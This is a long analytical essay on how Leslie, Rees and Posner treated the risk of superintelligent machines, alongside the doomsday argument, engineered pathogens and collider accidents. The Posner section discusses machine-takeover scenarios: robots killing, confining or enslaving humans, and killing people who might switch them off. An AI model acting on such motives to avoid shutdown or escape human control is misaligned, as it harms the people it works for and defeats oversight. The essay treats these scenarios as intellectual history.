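Leslie had several answers in the book, which Bostrom quotes at length. He first suggested that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He expected the next few centuries to be crowded if no disaster came, and he saw little chance that people would transfer human thought to machines in that time and call the results human. One could therefore apply the argument to those centuries and ignore the remote future. Bostrom objected that many who had thought seriously about the subject, including Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil, expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie had himself used forecasts of this kind to put computers on his list of dangers. He did not quite contradict himself, since computers could overtake us without anyone calling them human, but if the forecasts were right, he could not set aside the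 question of whether machines count.

Leslie also proposed that we may define the class more or less as we like. If an urn holds balls in many shades of red, pink and purple, the number of red balls depends on which shades we count as red, and different choices answer different questions. He likewise saw nothing wrong with counting descendants of "godlike intelligence" as human, or with leaving them out if one cared only about the future of people like ourselves. This comes close to letting the reader exclude machines, but Bostrom told Hanson that, as far as he knew, Leslie had never considered excluding them on the grounds that they were too different.

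Choosing the reference class freely causes trouble when different classes bear on the same event. Bostrom imagined that the group of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. If you begin with a 25 percent chance that this will happen before 2100, you get a different probability depending on whether you apply the argument as one of all humans or as one of that group. Leslie's reply to such problems, which he credited to Carter, was that a narrower class calls for a different prior. Bostrom answered that the ordinary evidence about extinction is the same whichever class you choose, so it can compensate for one choice at most. His objection applies directly to machines replacing humans. If machines take over in 2100 and last for a million years, that single event cannot have both a 20 percent and a 0.02 percent chance of happening.

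Leslie's doubt about machine consciousness suggests a way to choose. If only conscious beings can be observers, unconscious machines do not count, and the argument makes a takeover by them, which Leslie thought would be a catastrophe, more likely. The argument also makes the huge civilisation of conscious machines that the enthusiasts wanted less likely. The essay does not draw this conclusion, which has an odd consequence. A forum post, *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom*, imagines that we find trillions of self-copying probes spread across the galaxy. The discovery would change what we expect for our own species, but it seems strange that our prospects should also depend on whether the probes are conscious.

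### Objections to the argument itself

Critics have also attacked the argument on grounds unrelated to machines. According to Reilly, the chief objection may be that anyone in the past could have reasoned the same way. An ancient Roman, for example, could have wrongly concluded that the end was near. Leslie replied that the Roman really was in an unlikely position, and that the population explosion of the last two centuries has changed the odds for us. The first point is a good answer, because sound reasoning about probabilities will mislead the few people whose position is unusual. We therefore cannot infer from the Roman's mistake whether we are making one.

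The philosopher Mark Greenberg raised a more basic objection in *Apocalypse not just now* (London Review of Books, 1999). Drawing a low number is evidence for a small lottery only if the draw was random and that ticket was certain to be in the urn even if the lottery was small. Suppose an urn contains either all the tickets from 1 to 100 or any ten of them. Drawing ticket 3 doesn't help you tell which, because ticket 3 might have been missing from the smaller set. Greenberg argued that human beings cannot meet both conditions. If you could have had any place in a long human history, you might never have existed in a short one. If you were certain to exist in the short one, you were bound to be among the early people, so finding yourself there tells you nothing about how long human history will be.

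Leslie answered that the only probability that matters is that of finding oneself in the twentieth century, given that one has been born. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie insisted that we need consider only the actual course of history, in which a vast future population would still make us exceptionally early. Greenberg thought this begged the question, and he seems to be right. If many people come after us, we are early by definition, but unless we could have been among those later people, this gives us no reason to doubt that they will come.

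Other critics accept Leslie's shift towards early extinction but think it is cancelled by another. They argue that your existence is evidence that many people will exist, because a larger population offers more chances to be born. In Leslie's figures, the long future contains a thousand times as many people. Its odds would rise a thousandfold because you exist, then fall by the same factor because you were born early, leaving the risk of early extinction at 5 percent. Bostrom credits the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. He noted that it would leave our expectations for humanity and "its robotic descendants" exactly as they were.

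Leslie rejected the idea that a person's own existence is evidence that more people exist. In his example, God tosses a coin once and creates ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. According to Leslie, someone who finds himself alive should still think heads and tails equally likely, because people who were never created do not find themselves anywhere. He agreed that repeated tosses would be different, since most of the people who then existed would owe their lives to heads. Bostrom replied that someone created by a single toss should also favour heads if enough other observers exist however the coin falls. The existence of many intelligent aliens would therefore weaken the doomsday argument, a point he did not find in Leslie's work.

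In *Preprint archive*, an annotated list of papers, Bostrom says that anyone who takes our existence as evidence for a large population must face the case of the "Presumptuous Philosopher". This philosopher becomes almost certain, before anyone has done an experiment, of whichever theory of the universe implies more observers. Bostrom still thinks the doomsday argument fails. Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, treated the assumption that we are a random sample as a testable claim and concluded that the tests count against it.

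If the argument fails, Leslie's risk of extinction goes back to 5 percent for all causes together, and people who repeat his higher figure, as Joy did, are repeating the result of a faulty inference. Bostrom (2009) was more careful and noted that the 30 percent rests partly on a "controversial" argument. The hazards remain, and so does whatever share of the 5 percent Leslie would have given to computers. Whether machines can be observers would still affect how bad it would be if they replaced us, but no longer how likely that is. Judging the likelihood would require evidence about the machines, such as how fast they are improving and whether people could control them.

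## Rees's 2003 account of superintelligent machines

When Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, Kurzweil's forecasts and Joy's essay had already reached a wide public. Rees gave superintelligent machines a few pages. The chapter list reproduced by eCampus has no chapter on AI, but it gives ten pages to asteroid impacts, twenty to the "Pascalian wager" of extreme risks and six to the doomsday argument. The machines appear early, in a sixteen-page chapter called "Technology Shock", alongside drugs, implants and genetic changes that might alter human character. The book therefore introduces AI as one of the ways science might change human beings, before later chapters cover nuclear weapons, terrorism and laboratory accidents.

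Rees's mechanism was Good's intelligence explosion, which he called the singularity, Vinge's term. He warned that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans make. Good had said nearly the same in 1965, but with his proviso about control. Rees left out the proviso, so his warning can mean either that people will stop inventing because machines do it better or that no people will be left to invent anything. He said little about how machines might take over, what aims they would have or whether anyone could confine them, though Vinge had discussed confinement at length ten years earlier.

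Rees was skeptical of people who expected superintelligent machines soon. Kurzweil had claimed that the twenty-first century would bring twenty thousand years of progress at the current rate. Rees called this a rhetorical flourish, since nobody can measure progress except in narrow fields. He placed belief in the singularity at the outer edge of scientific prediction and compared it with some Christians' belief that they will be carried up bodily to heaven in the last days. This comparison is not an argument against the singularity, because its believers' resemblance to a sect has no bearing on whether each generation of machines could design a better one. Despite his skepticism, Rees thought we should not rule out Moravec's idea that some people alive at the time might escape death by moving their minds into machines.

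Rees was vague about timing. In an interview about the book, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he said that character-changing drugs, genetic alteration and brain implants were science fiction for the moment, "but may not be 50 years from now". Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, had given dates for machines of human ability, which readers could check. In the same interview Rees called miniaturisation and information technology "benign", because they improve people's lives without using up more raw materials. He was talking about the environment, but if he had ranked computers among the worst dangers of the century, he would probably have added a qualification.

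Rees also did not treat the end of human dominance as a disaster in itself. In *Our Final Hour* (Rees, 2003), the American edition, he compared humanity to the first creatures that crawled onto dry land more than three hundred million years ago. If something had killed them, land animals might never have evolved. He thought the "post-human potential" was similarly so immense that nobody would want human actions to cut it off. Our descendants might be products of genetic engineering, machines or some mixture of the two. Intelligent machines could therefore be both a danger to humanity and part of the future that Rees wanted to protect. Leslie had withheld his approval of artificial successors until someone could tell him whether they would be conscious. Rees was more at ease with such successors, perhaps because cosmologists are used to thinking about billions of years, over which no species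 stays the same.

### The writers Rees relied on

Rees told Vision that he was no expert in many of the sciences he covered and had tried to quote people who were. For superintelligence he turned to Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec, the three leading futurist writers, and for self-copying nanomachines to Drexler. The remark about the last invention comes from Good, but Vinge had quoted it in his 1993 paper, where Rees could have found it.

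He also knew Joy's essay. According to a hostile note on the book (Fourmilab 2003), Rees labelled nearly everyone he named to show whether he approved of them. He called Kurzweil a "guru" and the physicist Freeman Dyson a "futurist", but described Joy as the co-founder of Sun Microsystems and inventor of the Java programming language. (According to the note, James Gosling did most of the work on Java.) The labels suggest that Rees trusted Joy, a worried engineer, more than the enthusiasts Kurzweil and Dyson. But Joy had learned to fear robots from Kurzweil, so the two gave Rees much the same evidence on this subject.

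Joy's influence also shows in how the book groups its hazards. Turney's (2003) review for *The Independent*, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, lists the emerging technologies that Rees feared as genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines and super-intelligent robots, the same three that Joy had grouped together in 2000. Rees titled another chapter "Slowing Science Down?", a question Joy had also asked.

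Rees therefore drew the idea of dangerous AI from the futurists, and did not claim to have reached it independently. His assessment of the danger was more his own, since he discounted the futurists' confidence and ranked AI below biological weapons, which they had mostly ignored, because biological weapons needed no breakthrough.

### What the fifty-fifty figure means

In his best-known estimate, Rees put the odds that "our present civilization on Earth" would survive to 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". The physicist Robert Park quoted Rees's sentence in full in *End of the world?*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology.

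When Vision asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, Rees said no. He meant a 50 percent chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that "everyone is going to be wiped out". He repeated this in 2018, in a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *On the Future by Rees*, saying he had not thought we would wipe ourselves out, only that we would be lucky to avoid devastating breakdowns. These explanations differ a little from the sentence in the book, because a civilisation could suffer a setback on the scale of a nuclear war, recover within a few generations, and so survive.

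His publishers blurred the distinction. Rees recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?* that he had called the book *Our Final Century?* but the British publisher deleted the question mark. One British subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. The publisher's description, which the bookseller QBD Books reproduces in *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives "our species" only a 50/50 chance. The philosopher A. C. Grayling's review, *Apocalypse Now* (Grayling), reported the figure as humankind's chance of surviving the century, then added "at least without one or more major catastrophes". In November 2026, Yetman (2026) still presented the figure as humanity's odds of surviving the century.

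Rees's figure is therefore not comparable to Leslie's 30 percent, which was his estimate of the risk of human extinction within five centuries. Someone could accept both numbers, or agree with Rees about civilisation but think Leslie much too gloomy about extinction.

Rees did not derive the number from separate estimates for each hazard, so it does not show how much of the risk he attributed to AI. Turney called it "pretty much guesswork", and Rees came close to agreeing when he told Vision that the odds showed he was "very open-minded" about how the century would go. Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, summarising a Reuters story of June 2003, reports that he said the odds of an apocalyptic disaster had risen from 20 percent a hundred years earlier to 50 percent. The 20 percent figure is puzzling, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did not exist in 1903.

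### Bio error, bio terror and the bet

Turney wrote that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees more than anything else in the book, and that ultra-virulent pathogens were closer to reality than his other nightmares. Bio-terror is the deliberate release of a pathogen, and bio-error is an accident with the same effect. Building a nuclear weapon requires large, conspicuous factories, but a biologist can engineer a pathogen with small equipment that has many innocent uses. Rees told Vision that only a tiny fraction of people want to cause such harm, but that new technology would make each of them more dangerous and a more interconnected society would be easier to hurt.

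In the cases that troubled Rees, someone malicious or careless uses a powerful tool. A superintelligent machine does not fit this pattern well. It could improve itself and displace its makers without a malicious user, and it might result from work that everyone involved thought was going well.

In 2002 Rees backed his fear of a biological disaster with a public bet on Long Bets, a website for wagers on matters of public importance. He predicted that a single act of bioterror or a single bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. Under the terms Ostertag quotes, the casualty figure would be the highest given by any of three health bodies, including the World Health Organization. It would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly. The bet was therefore easier for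 Rees to win than one about a million deaths. Turney described it at the time as a bet about deaths, and Rees himself remembered it that way in 2018.

Rees recalled that he had put the chance of a biological event with a million casualties at 50 percent over eighteen years. Hanson called that "crazy huge" and said that he and many others would have been happy to bet against it. The estimate is bold, since at a constant rate it implies about a 98 percent chance of at least one such event by 2100. A million casualties would not end civilisation, but anyone who expected such events every couple of decades would have good reason to fear a far worse one within the century. Biology alone could therefore account for much of Rees's fifty-fifty estimate of civilisation surviving the century.

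The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400 to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, sets out both cases. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction and that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it. Rees replied that a single success is too many if the damage spreads around the world, and that a long run of small gains can end in one sudden loss. He said he fervently hoped to lose the bet.

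Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. According to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, by Matt Ridley, a friend of both, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

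With weeks to go, Ridley found that none had. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) wrote of "my winning the bet" and added that this did not resolve the scientific question. He had already told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought he had probably been wrong despite winning the bet. Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak. Most members of a World Health Organization advisory group disagree, writing in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

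The result is weak evidence about whether Rees was right to fear biology, but the terms show how specific he was willing to be. He named an event, a number of casualties and a closing date, and bet money on the prediction, but he made no comparable prediction about machines.

### Particle accelerators and the missing sum for AI

Rees was also much more exact about physics experiments. His main example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which smashes atomic nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Before it opened, some physicists asked whether such concentrated energy could destroy the Earth or even the universe. It might create a black hole, or a strangelet, a dense lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. It could also shift space into a different state, the accident that had preoccupied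 Leslie.

The best evidence that the collider was safe came from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been hitting each other and everything else in space for billions of years. In 1983 Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut pointed out that some of these collisions are more violent than any an accelerator could produce. If such collisions could wreck space, they would already have done so.

Evidence of this kind can make the risk very small, but it cannot prove that the risk is zero. Physicists at CERN, the European particle laboratory, had argued in 1999 that the chance of the collider causing a catastrophe was below one in fifty million. About six billion people were alive, so a one-in-fifty-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. No ethics committee would approve an ordinary experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. This figure also leaves out everyone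 who would have been born later, whom Rees cared about a great deal.

He called this kind of reasoning Pascal's wager, after the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. Park agreed that the most important issue was Rees's question of "who should decide, and how" when an experiment carries a tiny risk of utter calamity. But he warned that excessive caution is dangerous too. He argued that if HIV had appeared ten years earlier, nobody could have identified the infection before patients developed AIDS, and that only advanced science could deflect an asteroid.

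The book makes no such calculation for AI, for understandable reasons. A committee can refuse to switch on a collider because it is a single machine with an opening date, but in 2003 nobody was asking permission to start up a superintelligence. Cosmic-ray collisions had also provided evidence about the danger from colliders long before anyone built one, and there was no similar natural evidence about thinking machines. Rees had published research on the physics, but he relied on other people for his understanding of computers.

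But most of these excuses would apply to grey goo too. Nobody had built a self-copying nanomachine either, and Rees thought a runaway one very unlikely. According to Park, he still treated it as a Pascal's wager, in which one multiplies the tiny odds by a death toll that might include everybody. Park himself put the odds at zero, because bacteria already behave as grey goo is supposed to, and they stop when they run out of food. Rees could have started from a guess for AI too. If the chance of machines killing everyone were one in a million, the expected toll would be 6,000 deaths, fifty times the collider's.

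Rees may have found it harder to settle how much would be lost if intelligent machines replaced humans than how likely that was. A strangelet would leave nothing of value behind, whereas intelligent machines might fill the galaxy with thought, and Rees did not want to close off a post-human future. To calculate the expected loss, he would have had to decide whether a world inherited by machines counts as a catastrophe, a success or something in between.

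### Rees and Leslie

Rees and Leslie had known each other's work for years through cosmology. Both wrote about the anthropic principle, the idea that what we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. Brandon Carter, who named the principle and later devised the doomsday argument, had the same supervisor at Cambridge as Rees. In *Just Six Numbers* (1999), Rees borrowed Leslie's example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he is still entitled to look for an explanation. Rees thought we are likewise entitled to look for an explanation of why the universe's physical constants allow life.

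They also exchanged ideas about extinction. In the abstract of his 1999 report, Leslie cited "a recent book by England's Astronomer Royal" for the danger that a very high-energy experiment might upset a field that fills all of space. The report came four years before *Our Final Century*, so the book must be one of Rees's earlier works on cosmology. Leslie listed computers replacing humans in the same sentence, but did not cite Rees for that. Rees then wrote a short chapter on Leslie's subject, "The Doomsday Philosophers", in which he explained the doomsday argument with urns of numbered tickets and named both Carter and Leslie.

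The doomsday argument could hardly have produced the fifty-fifty figure, because it concerns the total number of people who will ever be born, and births can continue after a civilisation collapses. On machines, too, Rees seems to have owed Leslie little, since he went directly to the futurists and was more interested in runaway self-improvement than in whether successors would be conscious. But he had evidently read Leslie's catalogue of hazards, so his book and Leslie's should not be counted as entirely independent surveys that both listed machines.

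### The reviews of 2003

Reviewers who mentioned superintelligent machines did so only as one item in a list. Turney included super-intelligent robots in a sentence on new technologies, then wrote about terrorism, biology and alien life. Park named superintelligent computers at the end of a sentence, after out-of-control nanomachines. He spent two paragraphs explaining why grey goo would starve and none on whether computers could become superintelligent. BBC News ended its list of man-made disasters with "even a take-over by super-intelligent machines", and the word "even" marks this as the most far-fetched. Machines were most prominent in the Reuters story, which put "rogue machines" among the biggest threats, alongside nuclear terrorism and engineered viruses.

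Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, left out machines. He sorted the direct threats by the people who might cause them: governments with terrible weapons, individuals or groups driven by ideology, and scientists who might destroy the world by mistake. He doubted the fifty-fifty odds because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, and he wanted to read more about the hazard of natural diseases such as AIDS and SARS.

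Other short accounts of the book emphasized different dangers. Publishers Weekly opened with runaway nanomachines, then covered superpathogens and particle experiments, and Universe Today listed environmental disaster, bioterrorism and exotic physics. Even the publisher's description, which was meant to alarm people into buying the book, picked out viruses, nanotechnology and environmental catastrophe. Rees had given reviewers little to argue with on AI. They could discuss his bet about engineered disease and the controversy among physicists over the collider, but on superintelligence they had a few pages of other people's forecasts, which Rees himself had compared to a religious belief.

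## Posner's 2004 account of superintelligent robots

Leslie and Rees had both discussed intelligent machines as possible heirs of the human race. In Richard Posner's book, published in November 2004, the machines are more like conquerors. His scenario has robots reach human intelligence and then surpass it, after which they might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". If they enslaved us, they would use mind-control technologies to make revolt impossible, as in the film *The Matrix*. Rosen (2004) quoted the passage in *Risky Business*, a review for Slate, within two weeks of the book's publication.

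Only the first of these fates would end the human species, since people in zoos could go on having children and slaves might be numerous. Posner's subject was wide enough to include all three. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review in the Journal of Economic Literature, describes the book's scope as any risk that could at worst end advanced civilisation, humanity or all life on earth.

Each fate also implies a different reason for machines to stop obeying. A machine might kill people because they were in its way or because they might switch it off. It would keep them in a zoo only if it took an interest in them. Slavery makes sense only if people can do something useful that machines cannot do with fewer resources, which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence. In *The Matrix* the machines farm human bodies for energy, although a body gives out less energy than its food contains. Killing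 is therefore the most plausible of the three, and it requires no malice. Machines might stop obeying because, as Vinge argued in 1993, competition favours machines without strict rules.

The robots would not have to be conscious to bring about any of the three fates; they would need only goals and the ability to pursue them. Leslie's doubt about machine consciousness is relevant to whether anything of value would remain after the robots won, but humans would lose in either case.

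It is harder to judge whether anyone could build such robots, and Posner was no expert. He defended writing outside his field in August 2004, in a series of guest posts on the law professor Lawrence Lessig's blog that ended with *A Few Closing Thoughts* (2004). He argued that an outsider can criticise experts if he knows enough to follow them and to spot contradictions, bias and careless use of evidence. This works best when the experts have published evidence to check. Posner informally surveyed the scientific literature on global warming and, according to Parson, found that the consensus outweighed even mild skepticism by 53 to 2. He could not have done the same for superintelligence, because there was no consensus to count and the best-known predictions were extrapolations like Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

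### The four classes of catastrophe

Posner sorted his hazards into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes, and intentional catastrophes, the four classes Powell's lists in the book's table of contents. He chose one hazard from each for full treatment: asteroid impacts, the strangelet accident in a particle collider, global warming and bioterrorism.

Superintelligent robots fit best among the scientific accidents, alongside strangelets and grey goo. The order of hazards in the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's review of the book in The New York Review of Books supports this grouping. He listed "mechanical super-intelligence" after laboratory accidents, genetically modified crops and artificial life, and before species loss and greenhouse pollution.

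But "accident" is an awkward word for what Posner described, because the builders of a superintelligent robot would have succeeded in making what they set out to make, whereas a collider that destroyed the planet would be an experiment gone wrong. If machines took over gradually as companies came to rely on them, the result would be more like global warming, an unwanted consequence of useful activity. The robots' own actions would be deliberate, but they would not belong in Posner's last class either, because Parson defines that class by malevolent human agency.

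The choice of class matters because Posner proposed different remedies for different classes. He wanted a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of risky experiments, a tax on emissions to address global warming, and stronger policing against terrorism. A review of experiments might catch a superintelligence that one laboratory was building openly. It would be much less useful if the danger came from thousands of companies making small improvements, in which case a tax or a treaty might be a better model.

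Posner chose the strangelet to represent scientific accidents, although most physicists thought a strangelet disaster almost impossible. The collider already existed, and two teams of scientists had published upper limits on the probability, so he had numbers to work with. Nobody had produced comparable figures for robots.

### *The Matrix* and *Oryx and Crake*

Posner took much of his imagery from films and novels. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review, lists *Armageddon*, *Deep Impact*, *Outbreak*, *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines*, *The Matrix* and Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* (2003) among the works he cited. It also notes that *The Matrix* had become his favourite film. Parson found "detailed and affectionate accounts" of *The Matrix* and *Oryx and Crake* in Posner's early chapters.

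Rosen reports that Posner said *Oryx and Crake* had inspired the whole book. In the novel, a gifted scientist genetically engineers a gentler species to replace humanity and releases a plague to make room for it. The novel has no intelligent machines, and its plot is closer to Posner's worry about bioterrorism than to his account of robots.

The intelligent machines in *The Matrix* gave Posner a picture of a defeat that the victims never notice, because the machines feed them the illusion of ordinary life. The illusion seems to have interested him as much as the machines did. When he discussed the film on Lessig's blog, he praised a comment by an economist of virtual worlds and pointed readers to writing on the laws that should govern such worlds.

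Posner also thought that fiction distorts people's judgement of danger, though accounts of his view differ. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), a summary of a radio interview, he warned that science fiction lulls people into underrating threats because the catastrophes it depicts often fail to happen. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005), a note in the University of Miami Law Review, says he argued that novels and films sometimes exaggerate the risks. A film can make a danger look larger to one person and persuade another that it exists only in films. For robots, the tendency to dismiss the danger is probably stronger, since almost everyone had seen robots in the cinema and nobody had seen a dangerous one anywhere else. Posner may have encouraged this reaction by comparing his robots with *The Matrix*.

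Posner gave another reason for public indifference, which Stone quotes: "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention." His example was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who predicted in 1991 that burning oil fields in the Gulf could cause crop failures like those of 1816, "the year without a summer". Predictions about thinking machines had also failed. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none had been built by 2004.

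### The reply to David Friedman

Posner's most distinctive contribution to the subject is a short reply to David Friedman, an economist and law professor. Friedman had described the possible reward of rapid scientific progress as "the conversion of humans to more or less immortal near-gods". In *Catastrophe*, Posner (2004) called this "a dubious plus", and said the benefit would certainly be smaller than the harm of extinction. He added that the conversion could itself be considered a form of extinction, because of the great discontinuity between a person and a near-god. He compared this to early hominids, which we regard as having died out rather than as having turned into us.

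Posner argued that even if rapid progress could make everyone nearly immortal, the benefit would be smaller than the possible loss from taking very large risks to achieve it. He also suggested that near-immortality might not be a benefit at all. On that view, progress could lead to extinction even if it went as its admirers hoped.

Posner cared about whether the beings of the future would still be human, which put him directly at odds with transhumanism. Transhumanists hoped to survive by changing, but if a person who merges with a machine is no longer human, merging does not prevent humans from being replaced. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns the future of Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world of flourishing near-gods would not be a disaster under that definition, and might be the future it was meant to protect.

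The hominid comparison is weaker than it looks. No individual hominid became a modern human, because the change took a huge number of generations, whereas Friedman's people would live through the conversion themselves. Someone who gets a better memory one year and a slower-ageing body the next can remember being the earlier person, and may see no point at which anybody died. We also don't usually think our ancestors suffered a catastrophe by having descendants unlike themselves. To show that becoming near-gods would be a loss, Posner would have to say what we value in human life that near-gods would lack. His argument is stronger against replacing a mind all at once with one that shares little with it.

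Posner's reply gives a reason to count the loss of humanity as extinction even if its successors are conscious, happy and descended from us, whereas Leslie and Rees could both have accepted some artificial successors.

### Posner's sources on AI

Friedman, a colleague in Posner's own field, is the clearest link between Posner and the futurists. Posner met the hope of immortal near-gods through him, much as Leslie had met the idea of machine successors through Tipler. Friedman's book *Future Imperfect* (2008) covers life extension, nanotechnology, virtual reality and artificial intelligence. Its description lists effective immortality and the elimination of our species among the possible results of changes already under way. The book came out four years after Posner's, so Posner must have been answering a draft or another piece by Friedman.

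Posner's source for the idea of superintelligent robots is less clear. The complete review's *Catastrophe* counts 706 notes to 265 pages of text in his book, but the only parallel in the passage that reviewers quoted is a film. Neither Rosen nor the reviewer for Mises Daily mentions Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge or Joy. These omissions are weak evidence of whom Posner had read, because reviewers had no particular reason to trace the origins of a hazard they found far-fetched.

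The mix of hazards is a better clue to Joy's influence. Posner's survey includes engineered viruses, self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent robots, which matches Joy's grouping of technologies. But Posner put bioterrorism in a separate category, intentional catastrophes, so Joy's influence is less apparent in his book than in Rees's.

Posner very probably knew Rees's book too, since it had appeared the year before and both men used the Brookhaven collider as their main example of a scientific accident. But the collider had been a public controversy since 1999, so Posner could have learned of it elsewhere. There is less sign that he knew Leslie's book. Posner's table of contents has no heading for the doomsday argument, and he did not adopt Leslie's figure of 30 percent. According to Bostrom, Posner gave no numerical estimate for human extinction and described the risk only as "significant".

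The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff followed Posner's notes on research into human judgement and was uneasy about them. In his review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology), he found that the links between references and conclusions were not always clear, and that Posner often seemed to give equal weight to sources of very different quality. Research on human judgement has many experiments to draw on, whereas the literature on superintelligence in 2004 had almost none and ranged from careful argument to advertisement. A writer who weighted sources equally would therefore have been more likely to go wrong there.

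### "Decades of scientific advance"

Parson wrote that Posner mentioned many hazards but "quickly dismisses" most of them, for one of two reasons. Some, such as earthquakes and natural pandemics, were too small to count as true catastrophes. Others, such as self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people, would need decades of scientific advance before they became real threats. Parson added that Posner discussed these futuristic dangers just long enough to show his fondness for post-apocalyptic fiction.

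Parson was right that Posner did little with the robots. They have no heading in the table of contents. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* (Bailey, 2005) reports on a talk Posner gave about the book at a Washington research institute in March 2005. In that report, he put figures on bioterrorism, asteroids, the collider and abrupt global warming, but not on intelligent machines. The reviewers who summarised his proposals mention none aimed at AI. Yet he devoted two pages to punishing computer hackers, a passage that puzzled the philosopher Peter Singer in The New York Times Book Review and that Parson called a "strange rant".

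The word "dismisses" goes too far, though, because Posner did not think distant dangers should be ignored. He opened his fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, by saying that the total risk would be greater in several decades. He took modest comfort from this, since it left time to prepare against "the truly terrifying dangers that loom ahead", but added, "But we must begin." Superintelligent robots, if they were decades away, would be among the dangers for which he thought preparation should start early.

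Some of Posner's proposals were also broad enough to cover AI without naming it. He suggested a centre to assess catastrophic risks and a federal board with power to forbid research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. The board could have examined work on intelligent machines, but it would first have needed a way to decide which risks were undue, and Posner had not supplied one for robots.

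At the Washington talk, Posner said that gradual global warming did not justify emissions limits like those in the Kyoto Protocol, because better technology might solve the problem more cheaply in fifty or sixty years. The same argument for leaving robots to later, better-informed engineers is weaker, because the technological progress that might provide a solution would also bring the danger closer.

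Posner's sense of timing was not very reliable either. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) noted Posner's claim that engineers had already built "primitive nanotech assemblers" and that his first chapter had shown this. Peter found nothing in that chapter to support the claim, which he thought was false. If Posner was confused about whether early nanotech assemblers existed, his view of when superintelligent robots would arrive deserves little weight.

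### How reviewers received the robots

Most reviewers who mentioned the robots used them to show how strange the book was. Rosen listed them last among Posner's examples, after falling asteroids and grey goo, and complained of a "peculiar unreality" and a blindness to real threats. Geertz referred to "run-amok robots" and called Posner's survey of the dangers a "farrago". The reviewer for Mises Daily enjoyed the disaster scenarios most, partly because some were so "outrageously unlikely". None of these reviewers explained why machines could not become superintelligent or why people could be sure of controlling them.

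Other reviewers left out the robots. Fischhoff named asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and particle physics as examples of Posner's concerns, and the Complete Review added nanotechnology. Both may have followed the book's emphasis.

Peter made the opposite complaint, that Posner's survey of the risks "gave little attention to the risks of AI", though he praised it as thorough and unbiased. He guessed that Posner saw AI as an engineering problem that better laws would do little to solve, so expertise in law and economics would not help. This can be only part of the explanation. Whether a collider can produce strangelets is a question for physicists, but Posner wrote about it at length because somebody has to decide whether the experiment should go ahead. He could have asked who should make that decision about a superintelligent machine.

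The publisher also gave the robots less prominence over time. Its description of the 2004 hardback, which Labyrinth Books reproduces, includes "even conquest by superintelligent robots" among events that are possible and deserve serious thought. Its description of the 2006 paperback, available from Powell's, lists dangers "sufficiently likely to warrant careful study". This list still includes the asteroid, runaway warming, nanomachines, engineered smallpox and the collider, but not the robots.

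## Posner's cost-benefit method and the absence of a calculation for AI

Posner's book contains a method for putting a price on human extinction, and it would work for intelligent machines as well as for asteroids. The method starts with the average number of deaths per year. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, used the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 a year. A government should therefore compare a year's spending on sirens and warnings with 2,500 deaths, not the whole toll. To make the comparison in dollars, it also needs a value for a life.

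### How Posner priced extinction

Economists infer the value of a life by dividing what people charge to bear a small risk of death by the size of that risk. If each of a thousand workers wants an extra $7,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed, they receive $7 million in total and on average one dies, so the value is $7 million. According to Stone, Posner took $7 million as the average of published estimates, most of which lay between $4 million and $9 million. American regulations had implied far less consistent values, from $100,000 for a death caused by an unvented space heater to $92 billion for one caused by herbicides in drinking water.

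The payment people demand for taking a risk does not always rise in proportion to the risk. Russian roulette carries a one-in-six chance of death, which at $7 million a life would be worth about $1.2 million, but most people would demand far more to play. Posner thought the value of a life also changes when risks are very small, because people accept such risks for trivial benefits. He added that the studies came from rich countries and did not cover risks as small as that of extinction. He therefore valued a life at only $50,000 for the smallest catastrophic risks, a figure he considered conservative.

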